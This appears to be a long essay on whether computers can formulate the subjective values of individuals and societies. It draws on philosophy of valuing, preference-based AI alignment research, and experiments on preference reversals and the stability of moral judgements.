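# Can computers formulate the subjective values of individuals and societies?

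## The proposal and the five premises it needs

The proposal, which lies between philosophy and computer science, is that computers could formulate what a person or a society values. "Value" has several rival definitions. Here, a subjective value is whatever a particular person or group holds to be important, whether or not it is important independently of them. A formulation is an explicit statement of someone's values, in numbers, structure or words, that a person or a machine can apply to new cases. *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* (2024) gives two purposes for such work: keeping artificial intelligence (AI) systems in line with what people value, and helping individuals and communities make decisions that fit their own values.

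Mara, an invented example, is a nurse in the town where she grew up. A hospital abroad has offered her a better post, with training she has long wanted. Her aging father, who lives a few streets away, manages on his own for now and tells her to go. Mara has always said that family comes first, but she applied for the post. She has to answer soon, and she turns to a program advertised as helping people set out what matters to them.

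### Three things "formulate" can mean

The program's task would depend on the state of Mara's values. She may already have a clear view, for example that her father's last years matter more to her than her career. If so, the program only has to describe that view, and the description is right or wrong depending on whether it matches the view she already holds.

Mara may instead feel that leaving is wrong without being able to say why. The program might ask whether she would go if a cousin moved in with him, or if he came along. From her answers it might suggest that she is troubled by the thought of him falling ill among strangers, and she might recognise this at once. The program would then be making a half-articulate value explicit. Something was there beforehand, so the test is still whether the description is accurate. That is harder to judge here, because the main evidence is Mara's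 own recognition, and people also recognise themselves in descriptions that are merely flattering or well put. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) treats this situation as common, saying that people's values are often implicit in their thinking and that people can often express them only in concrete situations. A program therefore does better to ask why someone made a particular choice than to ask how she ranks freedom against safety in general.

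Or perhaps nothing in Mara yet determines how much of her career she would give up for her father, and the program's questions help her decide. There is some evidence that people are often in this position. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, reviewed studies in which methods of questioning that ought to be equivalent produced systematically different answers, and asked in what sense preferences exist if each method yields its own ordering of the options. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, make a more moderate claim, that people cannot know what they want in every possible situation and so construct specific preferences from more basic values. If that is right, a single session with the program would both describe Mara's basic concern for her father and her work and help her settle what that concern implies for this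 post.

A value that Mara has only just settled cannot be tested for accuracy, because she had no earlier value for it to match. One can still ask whether she knew the relevant facts, whether the questions pushed her, and whether she stands by the answer afterwards. The practical danger is that the program will present the new value as a description of one she already held. Mara would then think she had discovered something about herself, when the order of the questions had partly produced it.

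### Where the ambition comes from

The hope of calculating with values is much older than computers. In *The True Method*, an essay probably written in 1677, Leibniz observed that we check whether 1,677 times 365 makes 612,105 by working with the symbols, not by counting out piles of stones. He argued that if people had symbols as exact as numerals for all their thoughts, they could reason about morality, politics and law in the same way, and answer a doubter with "Let us calculate, sir." He always added that calculation delivers only what reasoning can draw from the information given, and that experience has to supply the information. A century later, Jeremy Bentham proposed calculating with pleasures and pains. His *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) makes the worth of a pleasure or pain depend on its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness, on its chance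 of leading to more of the same kind and of not leading to the opposite kind, and on the number of people it reaches. To judge an act, one adds up the pleasures and pains for each person affected, then combines the results for everyone. Bentham did not expect anyone to do this before every moral judgement. He also conceded that people who value a piece of land never think about the intensity of the pleasures it will bring, because nobody can estimate that before knowing how the owner will use it.

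Economists adopted the list, and Jevons wrote in *The theory of political economy* that "we must undoubtedly accept" it. By the early twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto and others had come to doubt the numbers. Someone who picks tea over coffee prefers tea, but her choice doesn't show that she likes it twice as much. According to the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Frank Ramsey in 1926 and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944 replied that choices between gambles reveal more about preferences than choices like hers. If a person's preferences meet certain conditions, her choices between gambles fix a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to the options she prefers, and only the zero and the unit of the scale remain arbitrary. The present wish for a statement of human values comes largely from AI research. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted on the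 political science blog Duck of Minerva, warned that a capable system optimises the objective its designers specify, even if they left something out or got something wrong, and that the values of the human race are very difficult to pin down. Researchers have since tried to express them in machine-readable form. *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2023), for example, proposes a formal model of them.

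### The argument

Written out as an argument, the proposal needs five premises.

1. Existence: people have values settled enough to record.

2. Evidence: what someone can observe of people, or ask them, is enough to identify those values.

3. Format: some explicit structure can hold the values without losing what matters in them.

4. Correction: errors and conflicts in people's values can be resolved on a principle that can itself be defended.

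5. Aggregation: there is a way to combine the values of many people into something that counts as their society's.

If all five premises hold, a computer could formulate the values of individuals and societies, and any remaining obstacles would be engineering problems, though perhaps hard ones. Little in the list is specific to machines. A biographer recording what Mara values would also need the premises of existence and evidence. A machine does require a stricter format, because a program, unlike a biographer, can't rely on a reader's judgment to fill the gaps.

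Computer scientists divide the work differently. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them* (2024) splits it into gathering evidence of people's values by asking questions or offering choices (elicitation), reconciling those values into a target for training a model, and training the model. Liscio and colleagues distinguish identifying which values bear on a situation, estimating how each person ranks them, and aggregating the rankings. Elicitation, identification and estimation correspond roughly to the evidence premise, and reconciliation and aggregation to the aggregation premise. Neither scheme has a separate step for asking whether the values exist beforehand or for deciding which of them to correct. But Liscio and colleagues allow that values can be "emergent", and they want people to reflect on the results and dispute them, which partly addresses both questions.

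The existence premise can be true to different degrees. Mara surely values her father's welfare and her work. It is much less certain that she has a settled view of how the two compare, and the findings that Slovic reviewed count against assuming she does. But how settled her values need to be depends on how the record of them will be used. A record could be true and useful even if it included only that both matter to her and that she has not decided between them.

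The evidence premise requires a person's values to be identifiable, meaning that no rival account of the person fits the evidence equally well. If Mara stays, love, guilt or fear of a strange country could each explain it. Asking her helps, but Liscio and colleagues point out that questionnaires often produce incomplete and hypothetical answers that do not match what people do in real life. It is also often hard to infer the value behind an action from the action alone. Liscio and colleagues propose using both what people do and the reasons they give for it, and guiding people through reflection and discussion with others. They also say outright that computation alone cannot identify people's values. This concession carries weight because they want to build such systems, but it counts only against a computer working by itself and leaves room for one working with the person.

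People who think some format can capture values still disagree deeply about which one. Hibbard (2015) argues in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that people cannot adequately describe their values by any set of rules, and that machines should learn them statistically instead. He accepts utility functions because they can express any preferences that are complete (every pair of options gets a ranking) and transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), and because they provide a way to resolve conflicts between rules. His view raises the question of what counts as a formulation. A statistical model might predict every choice Mara makes without anyone, even Mara, being able to tell from it what she cares about. Such a model would be useful, but it would not be an explicit statement of her values. Preferences also leave out her reasons, since they only rank options. A program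 that recorded "stay" above "go" would not record whether she preferred to stay out of love or guilt.

The proposal needs the correction premise because people's values can rest on mistakes or conflict with each other. The encyclopedia entry *Value, Subjective* mentions valuations shaped by marketing, by an addictive drug, or by a lack of relevant information, and concludes that a society may want to adopt valuations different from those its members would choose. Some corrections look harmless. If Mara wants to stay because she wrongly believes that nobody in town could look in on her father, she would presumably thank anyone who told her otherwise. Discounting her sense of duty because it came from a strict upbringing is harder to justify. Most people's values come from their upbringing, so a principle that excluded Mara's duty for that reason would exclude many other values too. Whoever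 writes the program has to say which influences disqualify a value and why. Finding an inconsistency between two values doesn't settle this, because it shows only that at least one of them has to change.

Aggregation extends the difficulty from one person to many. Suppose Mara's government wants a statement of what the public values in the care of old people. Mara, her father, the patients she would leave behind and the taxpayers will not agree. Bentham's sum would produce a total, but that total is not obviously a view the society holds. A preface published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences makes a related complaint that cost-benefit analysis cannot resolve a real conflict between basic values, because an overall score for a proposed dam or oil refinery presupposes general agreement on them. SCAI's *Question 6*, part of a research agenda from a Singapore conference on AI, describes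 finding the values for AI systems as the challenge of reaching a collective decision on matters of common concern. On that description, people have to decide together, and measuring what each of them thinks beforehand can at most prepare for that decision.

### Which uses need which premises

Describing one person's values requires only the premises of existence, evidence and format. Mara's program could report that she cares about her father and her training, that she is torn, and that part of her concern rests on a belief about the neighbours, and leave the rest to her. The report would succeed if it were accurate, even if her values were confused.

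Using the program to guide a decision also raises the question of correction. Before the program recommends that she take the post, or a hospital's system acts on her behalf while she is unconscious, someone must decide what to do about her false beliefs and conflicting commitments. Taking her values exactly as they stand is one option, and respect for her may make it a good one, but it needs a defence like any other.

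Speaking for a society requires the aggregation premise as well as the other four. A survey that reports how many citizens put family care above professional care does not need it, since it describes many individuals. The premise is needed when someone replaces the spread of answers with a single statement and calls it what the country values. Some real projects don't go that far. *Eliciting Public Values for Complex Policy Decisions*, by Keeney, von Winterfeldt and Eppel, describes two "public value forums" held with selected members of the West German public to inform long-term energy policy. The forums combined group discussion with structured questions about values, and one aim was to find out whether eliciting values from laypeople was feasible at all. Evidence that it was feasible would support the evidence premise, but would not settle whether the participants' combined values were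 West Germany's.

### Why the record can come before the metaethics

We can record what people value without first finding out what is really valuable. Nor do we need to settle the questions of metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks whether moral claims can be true or false, what would make them true, and how anyone could know. Moral realists hold that some things are valuable whatever anyone thinks of them. Relativists hold that things are valuable only relative to a person or a community, and other philosophers think that moral claims express attitudes and state no facts. But "Mara holds loyalty to her father to be important" is a claim about Mara, so realists and relativists can test it against the same evidence, much as a believer and an atheist can agree on how many people in a town go to church. Decision analysis, the discipline of structuring difficult choices, has long taken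 a similar approach. Pearl (1977) described it as treating value judgements, since the 1940s, as subjective and free to take any structure that is transitive.

To be neutral in this way, the record cannot treat all values as tastes, because people do not hold them all as tastes. *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades* (Meijer, 2018) explains the philosopher Charles Taylor's point with ice cream and a drowning child. If I stop wanting vanilla, yesterday's preference gives me no reason to choose it today. If I stopped caring whether people drown, I could not dismiss that as a change of mood, because I judge my wishes by a standard I take to be independent of them. If Mara thinks of her duty to her father in that way, a program that treats it like her liking for a warm climate misrepresents her, even if no independent standards exist. The program can avoid this error by recording that she regards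 the duty as binding, which does not commit anyone to agreeing with her.

Metaethics is harder to postpone when values need correcting. The Duck of Minerva post objects that AI researchers who talk of aligning machines with human values usually mean the user's preferences, and it argues that a system may need to refuse "bad preferences", such as a misanthrope's. A realist can say that the misanthrope is mistaken about what matters. A relativist can say that his preference conflicts with other things he or his community values. If it conflicts with neither, the relativist needs another reason to refuse it.

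## Values, preferences, desires and norms

A misanthrope may want other people to suffer and be ashamed of wanting it. Whether he values their suffering depends on what valuing is, and psychologists, economists and philosophers disagree about that. The disagreement affects what a program should measure. One program might record a person's choices and another the same person's convictions, and both could work perfectly and still produce different statements of that person's values.

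### Six accounts of valuing

Most psychologists treat values as broad, lasting aims. *Interdisciplinary Value Theory* (Steinert, 2023) traces much of the current view to Milton Rokeach, who in 1973 defined values as enduring beliefs that some way of behaving, or some end state, is preferable to its opposite. Rokeach thought that everyone has the same 36 values, half of them ends such as self-respect and half ways of behaving such as courage, and that people differ only in how they rank them. Shalom Schwartz, whose theory psychologists now use most, kept the idea that values are beliefs but linked them to emotion. He defines a value as a desirable goal that a person holds across situations, uses as a standard for judging actions and people, and considers more or less important than her other goals. Such goals are very general, and the psychologist Gregory Maio points out that two people who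 endorse the same value may interpret it differently. Knowing that Mara values loyalty, for example, would not tell us whether she thinks loyalty requires her to stay.

Economists usually work with preferences. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes a preference as a function that takes the state of a person and of the world and outputs her choice between options, regardless of how the function works internally.

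Philosophers have mostly tried to distinguish valuing from wanting. *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis, 1989) identifies valuing something with desiring to desire it. Someone who values exercise may not want to go running tonight, but she wishes she did. Lewis then defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions, though a person can value something without being in those conditions.

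In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) distinguishes values from desires by the source of the motive. A person's values are the principles and ends that she would set out, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as defining a good and defensible life. Together with her factual beliefs, they produce her judgements about what to do, all things considered. She also has motives that don't come from her values. Watson imagines a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. The player wants to injure his opponent even though he gives the injury no value at all, not merely a small value that other considerations outweigh. Values must still have some connection to motivation, because if an alleged value never inclined someone to act, we would doubt that she held it.

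In his essay "Valuing", Samuel Scheffler describes valuing something as a combination of belief, emotion and readiness to act. Someone who values a friendship believes that it is worthwhile, is open to feelings such as hurt when the friend lets her down, considers those feelings appropriate, and treats the friend's needs as reasons to do things. On this account, a person can believe that chess is worthwhile without valuing it herself, because she may lack the emotions and the readiness to act.

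Sotala defines values as mental representations that encode the brain's value function. In reinforcement learning, where an AI system learns from rewards, a value function scores each situation by the future reward the learner can expect from it. Sotala suggests that the human brain computes something similar and stores it, at least partly, as feeling. On this account, a concept that groups together situations in which someone has received rewards takes on a pleasant feeling, and she comes to value what it stands for in its own right. As evidence, Sotala cites a finding that the feelings high-school students attached to images of health-related behaviour predicted how much they engaged in it. Rats also normally dislike intense salt but come to like it when their bodies lack salt, as they should if feeling tracks expected reward. These findings fit the proposal but don't really test it, and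 Sotala concedes that it is not yet specific enough to make new predictions.

### Three hard cases

An addict takes a drug and wishes he did not want it. An engineer reports a safety defect, knowing that she will lose her job and gain nothing. The economist Amartya Sen calls acting against one's own advantage in this way "commitment", and used the idea to argue against reading preferences straight from behaviour. A husband stays in his marriage because he grew up with the norm that divorce is always wrong, though he no longer believes it.

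| What valuing is | Does the addict value the drug? | Does the engineer value public safety? | Does the husband value staying married? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having a lasting goal | No | Yes | Unclear: he may value tradition |
| Preferring, as shown by choice | Yes | She prefers reporting, for whatever reason | Yes |
| Desiring to desire | No | Only if she wants to want it | No |
| Judging worthwhile | No | Yes | No |
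| Belief, emotion and readiness to act | No | Yes, if she also feels for it | No |
| Having a concept charged with feeling | Only if he still likes it | Yes, if the idea moves her | Yes, if the norm still feels right |

Whether the addict is a counterexample to the economist's view depends on what "preference" means. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes being disposed to choose an option, liking it more, and judging it better all things considered. The addict chooses the drug, may no longer like it, and judges it worse than abstaining. An economist could reply that the addict would also choose a pill that removed the craving, and that this choice is just as observable. I think that is a fair reply, but the two choices conflict, and the choices alone give the observer no reason to favor either one.

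Lewis and Watson each offer such a ground, and each faces a version of the same objection. Harry Frankfurt explained which desires are truly a person's own by appeal to desires about desires. Watson replied that a desire about a desire is still only a desire, so it is just one more competing desire, and the addict may not care whether it wins. The same reply applies to Lewis if valuing is supposed to have more authority than wanting. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* argues similarly that unless Watson can give reasons for holding the "rational" values, he has only moved the regress from desires to values. This objection matters less for a record of someone's values, which need not show that the values are justified.

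Sotala would describe the addict as having bad feelings about being a drug user, or good ones about quitting. He focuses on liking because wanting and liking involve distinct brain processes, and a craving without liking seems closer to a compulsion than to a value. He calls this a preliminary conjecture and admits that his framework does not fully explain why people act against their higher-order desires.

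The engineer's case is harder for Lewis to explain. Suppose she wishes she cared less about safety because she has lost so much by caring about it. She then desires not to desire it, so on Lewis's account it is doubtful that she values safety at all, although she has just given up her job for it. Watson avoids this problem because he thinks people mostly ask which course of action is worth taking, rather than which desires they would like to have. If she acted on an unemotional judgement, Scheffler would have to say that she believes in safety without fully valuing it. Sotala has a similar difficulty, as he notes that less emotional people tend to make more utilitarian judgements, which his framework would not have predicted.

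The accounts differ most about the husband. Sotala draws on research suggesting that people absorb the norms of their surroundings in childhood, perhaps permanently between the ages of 9 and 15, so that the norms come to feel obvious. On his account, if the thought of divorce still fills the husband with dread, that feeling is part of his values. Watson uses almost the same case to argue that an aversion resting only on upbringing is not a value, even if the man still says that divorce is wicked and feels guilty at the thought of it. The aversion is not a value on Scheffler's account either, because the husband does not regard his guilt as deserved.

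If a subjective value is what someone considers important, Watson has the stronger argument. The husband feels bad about leaving, but he does not consider staying important. His feelings are still evidence, since people often care about things they cannot defend in words. Mara may feel guilty because of a conviction about what she owes her father, or only because of her upbringing, like someone Watson mentions who is reluctant to move away from her family. A program that measured only Mara's guilt could not distinguish between the two.

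### What counts as evidence

A psychologist who follows Schwartz would give Mara a questionnaire and compare the importance she attaches to different goals. An economist would wait to see whether she signs the contract, or find out what salary would make her sign. Someone following Lewis would ask whether she wants to keep wanting to stay. Watson would want her calm, considered view and some sign that it ever motivates her, and he warns that a strong desire can colour a person's judgement while it lasts. On Scheffler's account, her emotions also matter, as does whether she thinks they are deserved. Sotala would map the feelings attached to her concepts and the rewards those feelings came from.

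So two researchers could agree on every fact about Mara and still disagree about her values. More data of one kind would not settle the disagreement. If she signs the contract, the economist can say what she values, but Watson still needs to know whether she thinks she did the right thing. The evidence premise therefore depends on first deciding what valuing is, and a program's designers make that decision even if they never state it.

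### Preferences as a stand-in for values

AI researchers have mostly chosen to work with preferences, and there is a good case for doing so. Anyone can observe a choice and record it without deciding what is good for the chooser, so a designer who relies only on choices has less room to impose an idea of the good life on people. Economists can also model behaviour without knowing the reasons behind it, which Sotala counts as a strength. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue against the practice, but they call the assumption that people act to satisfy their preferences "wildly successful". They also grant that utility functions are useful because they are compact, whereas a long list of comparisons would give little guidance in a new situation.

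Their main objection is that a ranking discards the reasons and values behind it, which matter when someone faces an option the ranking did not cover. Sotala's example is American property law, which once gave landowners everything above their land to an indefinite height. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. Someone who knew only that owners preferred unlimited rights would see this as a loss for them, unless they also knew why owners wanted those rights and could see that a limit took little from them and made air travel possible.

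Preferences are also thin, in that they only rank one option above another. Many values are thick concepts, which describe and evaluate at once. To judge whether an act was helpful, for example, one has to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the act brought them closer to doing it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would model such evaluations separately first, then the attempt to weigh them together, and only then the decision. A defender of preferences could instead make the evaluations separate inputs to a utility function, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that this assumes people can always weigh their values on a single scale, and that the resulting number still doesn't show why they made the trade-off. Expected utility theory also covers only how to satisfy preferences under uncertainty, not which preferences are worth having, so it offers no grounds for criticising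 a misanthrope's preferences.

Developers commonly train chatbots on what researchers call preference data, which they collect by showing raters two answers and asking which is better. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) follows Zhi-Xuan and colleagues in reading these comparisons as judgements that an answer meets some standard in its context. A rater may mark the polite answer as better but privately enjoy the rude one. Her mark then records how she applies a norm, possibly one she does not endorse, so a developer would be wrong to treat it as her preference.

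Preferences can still be useful. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that learning a reward function can work for narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh their values together, and they present their paper as a broad critical review, not a decisive argument for any one thesis. But the defence that preferences require no theory of the good applies only to recording them. Anyone who makes satisfying them the goal has adopted a view about what is worth promoting.

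### How 94 AI papers treat values

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, tried to measure how common the substitution is. They picked four influential AI alignment papers, each with more than 1,000 citations, and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They sorted these by citation count, discarded papers that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. Two of the researchers read each paper and answered 13 questions about it, choosing between two answers or "not applicable". The table gives the results for ten of the questions and how often the readers agreed.

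| Question | Finding | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Does the paper define or describe value? | 79% do not | 75% |
| Are values measurable? | 90% treat them as measurable | 89% |
| Are values revealed preferences or prescribed principles? | 82% preferences, 9% principles | 86% |
| Do values show in individual interactions or form in a collective? | Most take the individual approach | 61% |
| Are values static or dynamic? | 53% static | 51% |
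| Is the description of values thin or thick? | 66% thin, 3% thick | 53% |
| Can values emerge in AI independently of its creators? | A few papers suggest so | 69% |
| Does the paper say which humans' values it means? | 91% name no specific group | 80% |
| Does it give the number of human raters? | 29 of the 94 do | 64% |
| Does it use utility maximisation? | 87% do, openly or implicitly | 84% |

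The other three questions were whether a paper treats value as one thing or many, whether its approach is abstract or concrete, and whether it holds that AI should follow human values.

Some of these numbers are much more reliable than others. Readers agreed only about half the time on whether values are static and whether a description is thin, so those percentages deserve little weight. Smart and colleagues report average agreement of around 85%, but the 15 rates they list average about 70%, perhaps because they resolved some disagreements afterwards. Their figures on raters also conflict. They say that 77% of the papers using human raters did not state how many there were, and that 29 papers did. If those 29 are the remaining 23%, about 126 papers used raters, but the sample contained only 94 papers.

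The way they chose the papers is a bigger problem. Three of the four starting papers have learning from human preferences or human feedback in their titles, and papers that cite them will often use the same method. Smart and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the figure for utility maximisation unsurprising. It also makes the 82% that equate values with preferences unsurprising. They concede too that the sample is small and that their questions are hard to reduce to two or three answers. The results describe one influential line of research up to 2024, which is too early to show whether the criticism by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues changed anything.

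The lack of definitions is harder to explain by the sampling, since researchers who study learning from preferences can still define what a value is. Ouyang and colleagues, in one of the four starting papers, were more careful than most. They said their method fitted the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labellers and researchers, and not to any broader notion of human values.

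## Whether people have settled values to record

Whichever account of valuing a designer adopts, a program can describe Mara's values accurately only if she had them before she was asked about them. Alexey Turchin, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, rejects this existence premise in the form that much AI research seems to need. He argues that "human values" are useful descriptions of behaviour, not real objects. If an engineer gives a machine a utility function, an investigator can be right or wrong about what it is. People's values are more like a mountain with several summits, which observers may count as one mountain or three depending on how closely they look.

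Turchin lists the assumptions behind talk of learning human values. These bear most directly on whether there is anything to learn:

- A person's values form a finite, stable set of facts about her, much simpler than a full description of her brain.
- They determine her choices, so an observer who knew them could predict what she will do.
- Her words, private thoughts, feelings and behaviour all point to the same values.
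- The values do not contradict one another, and she can put them in order.
- An observer can separate them from her biases, her other mental processes and the influence of her group.
- Asking about them does not change them.

He doubts all of these. Much of his evidence against the second comes from the social psychology of the 1960s and 1970s, and later work has undermined some of it. He cites the Stanford Prison Experiment of 1971, in which students playing guards soon abused students playing prisoners, as proof that a situation can override people's values. Thibault Le Texier went through the archives for *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019) and found that the experimenters had coached the guards to be harsh. Turchin also mentions patients who seemed to have two sets of preferences after surgeons separated their brain hemispheres, but he notes that researchers have challenged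 those results. Stanley Milgram's obedience studies have held up better. Jerry Burger repeated a shortened version and reported in 2009 that people obeyed almost as often as in the original.

Another of his examples is a 1973 study of theology students who passed a man in distress on their way to give a talk. About 10% of those in a hurry helped him, against 63% of those with time to spare. The sample was only 40 students. Even if the numbers are right, a student who hurried past may have valued both helping and keeping his word to the people waiting. Turchin adds that someone's traits or past behaviour predict what she will do in a new situation with a correlation of at most 0.3. But David Funder and Daniel Ozer (1983), in *Behavior as a Function of the Situation*, converted several famous situational effects, including the effect of hurry, into correlations and got only about 0.4. So if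 0.3 is too weak for values to count as real causes of behaviour, the case for situations is only slightly stronger.

Turchin sets too high a standard in his most demanding claim, that values would exist only if we could find a brain region that held them as explicit rules. Nobody has found a list of grammatical rules in a speaker's brain, yet a linguist's description of that speaker's grammar can be wrong. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *Real Patterns* (1991) that a description can capture something real if it lets us make predictions with less computation than we would otherwise need. Turchin concedes that descriptions of values are not arbitrary, because people's statements about their preferences certainly exist when they make them, but he doubts that anything deeper produces those statements. We can test that doubt, because if something deeper does produce Mara's answer, she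 should give much the same answer next week, or when someone words the question differently.

### When the answer depends on the question

The best-known tests of this kind use bets. In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked people to choose between two bets and to put a price on each. If both answers come from the same preference, people should put the higher price on the bet they choose. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Each bet pays about $3.95 on average.

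In the first experiment, 173 students made their choices and, about an hour later, named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Every time they had chosen the safe bet, 127 of them contradicted themselves by putting a higher price on the long shot. The second experiment used buying prices instead. In the third, 14 students saw each pair three times, were reminded of their earlier answers and encouraged to change them, and then played the bets for real money. The percentages below are calculated from the proportions that Lichtenstein and Slovic report.

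| | Selling price, imaginary bets | Buying price, imaginary bets | Selling price, real money |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 173 | 66 | 14 |
| Answers choosing the safe bet | 51% | 53% | 57% |
| Answers pricing the safe bet higher | 12% | 39% | 30% |
| Reversals after choosing the safe bet | 83% | 51% | 56% |
| Reversals after choosing the long shot | 6% | 27% | 11% |

Carelessness does not explain this pattern well. Suppose each student had one true ranking of the bets and made random slips, less than half the time, in both tasks. Such slips could not turn a majority into a minority, so if most students chose the safe bet, most should also have priced it higher. In all three experiments, most chose the safe bet but most priced the long shot higher. Slips could produce this result if people who prefer the long shot slipped far more often than others, but there is no obvious reason why they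 should. The students were not simply indifferent, either. In the first experiment they rated how strongly they preferred the bet they had chosen, and those who later reversed gave ratings as high as those who did not.

One student whom Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed afterwards had chosen the safer of two bets all three times. He had priced it at 400 points each time, and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. When asked, he said he was satisfied with both his prices and his choices. His answers were quite stable within each method, but his prices ranked the two bets in the opposite order from his choices.

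Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that someone pricing a bet starts from the amount she could win and adjusts downward, usually not far enough, whereas someone choosing between bets has no such starting point. They found the same reversals among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino, reported in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*. Economists were suspicious, and in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Grether and Plott (1979) tried to eliminate the effect with better controls and real payments. But among people who chose the safe bet, reversals rose from 56% without payment to 70% with it. In *The causes of preference reversal*, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman traced the effect mainly to people overpricing bets with a small chance of a large prize.

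Even if that diagnosis is right, people may still have settled preferences. They may prefer the safe bet, and pricing may be a bad way to find out. Later work gives this some support. Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, added repetition, feedback and market trading, and according to Collins and James (2015) this made reversals less frequent. In some experiments with repetition and feedback, the remaining reversals went about equally in both directions, as random errors would. This is hard to interpret because traders who see market prices may discover what they prefer or may just copy one another. The bets were also designed to be nearly equal in value. The experiments give good reason to doubt that people have an exact price in mind for a gamble, but they are much weaker evidence that people have no stable concerns at all.

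In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) asked 55 business students to write down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, to say whether they would pay that much for each of several products, and then to state the most they would pay. Students with numbers in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. An irrelevant number had influenced how much they would pay, but they still ranked the products sensibly, with nearly all of them pricing the keyboard above a trackball and a fine wine above an ordinary one. When Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis repeated the procedure in 2012 with other common goods, they found only a very weak effect, so the original figures probably overstate how much such numbers affect what people will pay.

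Moral opinions, like prices, are not always firm. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) gave 160 people a questionnaire on a clipboard, with twelve statements about moral principles or current issues. When someone turned the page, a patch of paper came off and exposed reversed versions of two statements, so that a person who had agreed that an act was wrong now seemed to have agreed that it was permissible. The experimenters then asked people to read out some of their answers and explain them. At least one reversed statement was accepted by 69% of participants, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of what they had marked.

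Some of them may have misread the sheet or been too polite to object, and a tick on a questionnaire is not a deep commitment. The result is still a problem for a program that helps people articulate their values, because it relies on Mara recognising her own view in its description. These people accepted as their own, and fluently defended, opinions they had rejected a few minutes earlier.

### Asking the same moral question twenty times

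Repeating a question on different days tests more directly whether an answer is settled. Most studies of this kind have asked about kidney allocation, partly because researchers have proposed building allocation rules from people's moral judgements. Those proposals assume that people have stable, well-defined moral preferences. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) examined that assumption by interviewing laypeople.

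Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of the two studies, which kept 52 of the 82 people recruited, the patients differed in the years of life they would gain, their elderly dependents, their time on the waiting list, their weight and the hours they could work after the transplant. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their features reordered to make the repetition harder to notice. For each pair, the researchers measured stability as the share of times a participant chose the patient they chose more often.

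On three easy pairs, where nearly everyone agreed, stability was above 99%. On three hard pairs it was between 86% and 88%, and only five people never changed an answer. One hard pair split the answers almost evenly, 53% to 47%, but individuals gave their usual answer 86% of the time. Someone who answered twenty times by tossing a coin would average about 59%. So most of the disagreement on that pair was between people who each had a fairly consistent view.

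Haste was not the cause of the changes. On that same pair, answers that went against a person's usual choice took 13.7 seconds on average, and the others took 9.1. The closeness of the decision mattered more. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person put on each feature, using a standard model of paired choices:

log [P(choose A) / P(choose B)] = Σ (weight of feature) × (A's value − B's value)

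If the weighted features nearly balance, the right-hand side is close to zero and the model predicts that the person will pick each patient about half the time. People did change their answers more often when the sum was small, as one would expect if they had settled weights but applied them with a little randomness. This also fits Boerstler and colleagues' suggestion that some people were indifferent between the two patients, in which case picking a different one each time would not be inconsistent.

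The researchers also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session, with less reassuring results. They checked how often two models made the same prediction across all possible pairs of patients. Two models of the same person did so 80% of the time, and models of two different people did so 73% of the time. As a benchmark, the researchers repeated the procedure with an artificial respondent that always followed one fixed rule. Its models matched only 89% of the time, because 60 answers are too few to recover even a perfectly consistent rule. The figure for real people was clearly lower, which suggests that some of them changed how they decided. The benchmark may be too strict, though, because its rule took one feature at a time in a fixed order, and the rules real people use may be harder for the models to recover.

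The samples were small. A larger follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), analysed 404 people who had completed three to five sessions within about two weeks. They changed their answers to repeated pairs between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Closer decisions were again less stable. This time the researchers estimated each person's weights only from pairs that were not repeated, so changing an answer to a repeated pair could not itself make that pair look close.

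They also found that people changed in different ways. About half relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues point out that these people might have been getting tired and taking a shortcut, or working out what they really cared about. A program should rely on their early answers if they were tired and on their late ones if they were learning. Another 153 people were unstable both in their answers and in the weights that best fitted them. A model trained on one of these people's answers was wrong about 16 percentage points more often than a model of someone in the most stable group. The researchers concluded that they could not tell from choices alone, even over several sessions, why a particular person had changed, and that they needed people's reasons as well.

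Both studies gave hypothetical cases to laypeople with nothing at stake, so doctors or patients might have been more consistent, or less. But the numbers do not seem specific to decisions about kidneys. Boerstler and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong in which 8% to 20% of people changed their minds about whether to sacrifice some people to save others.

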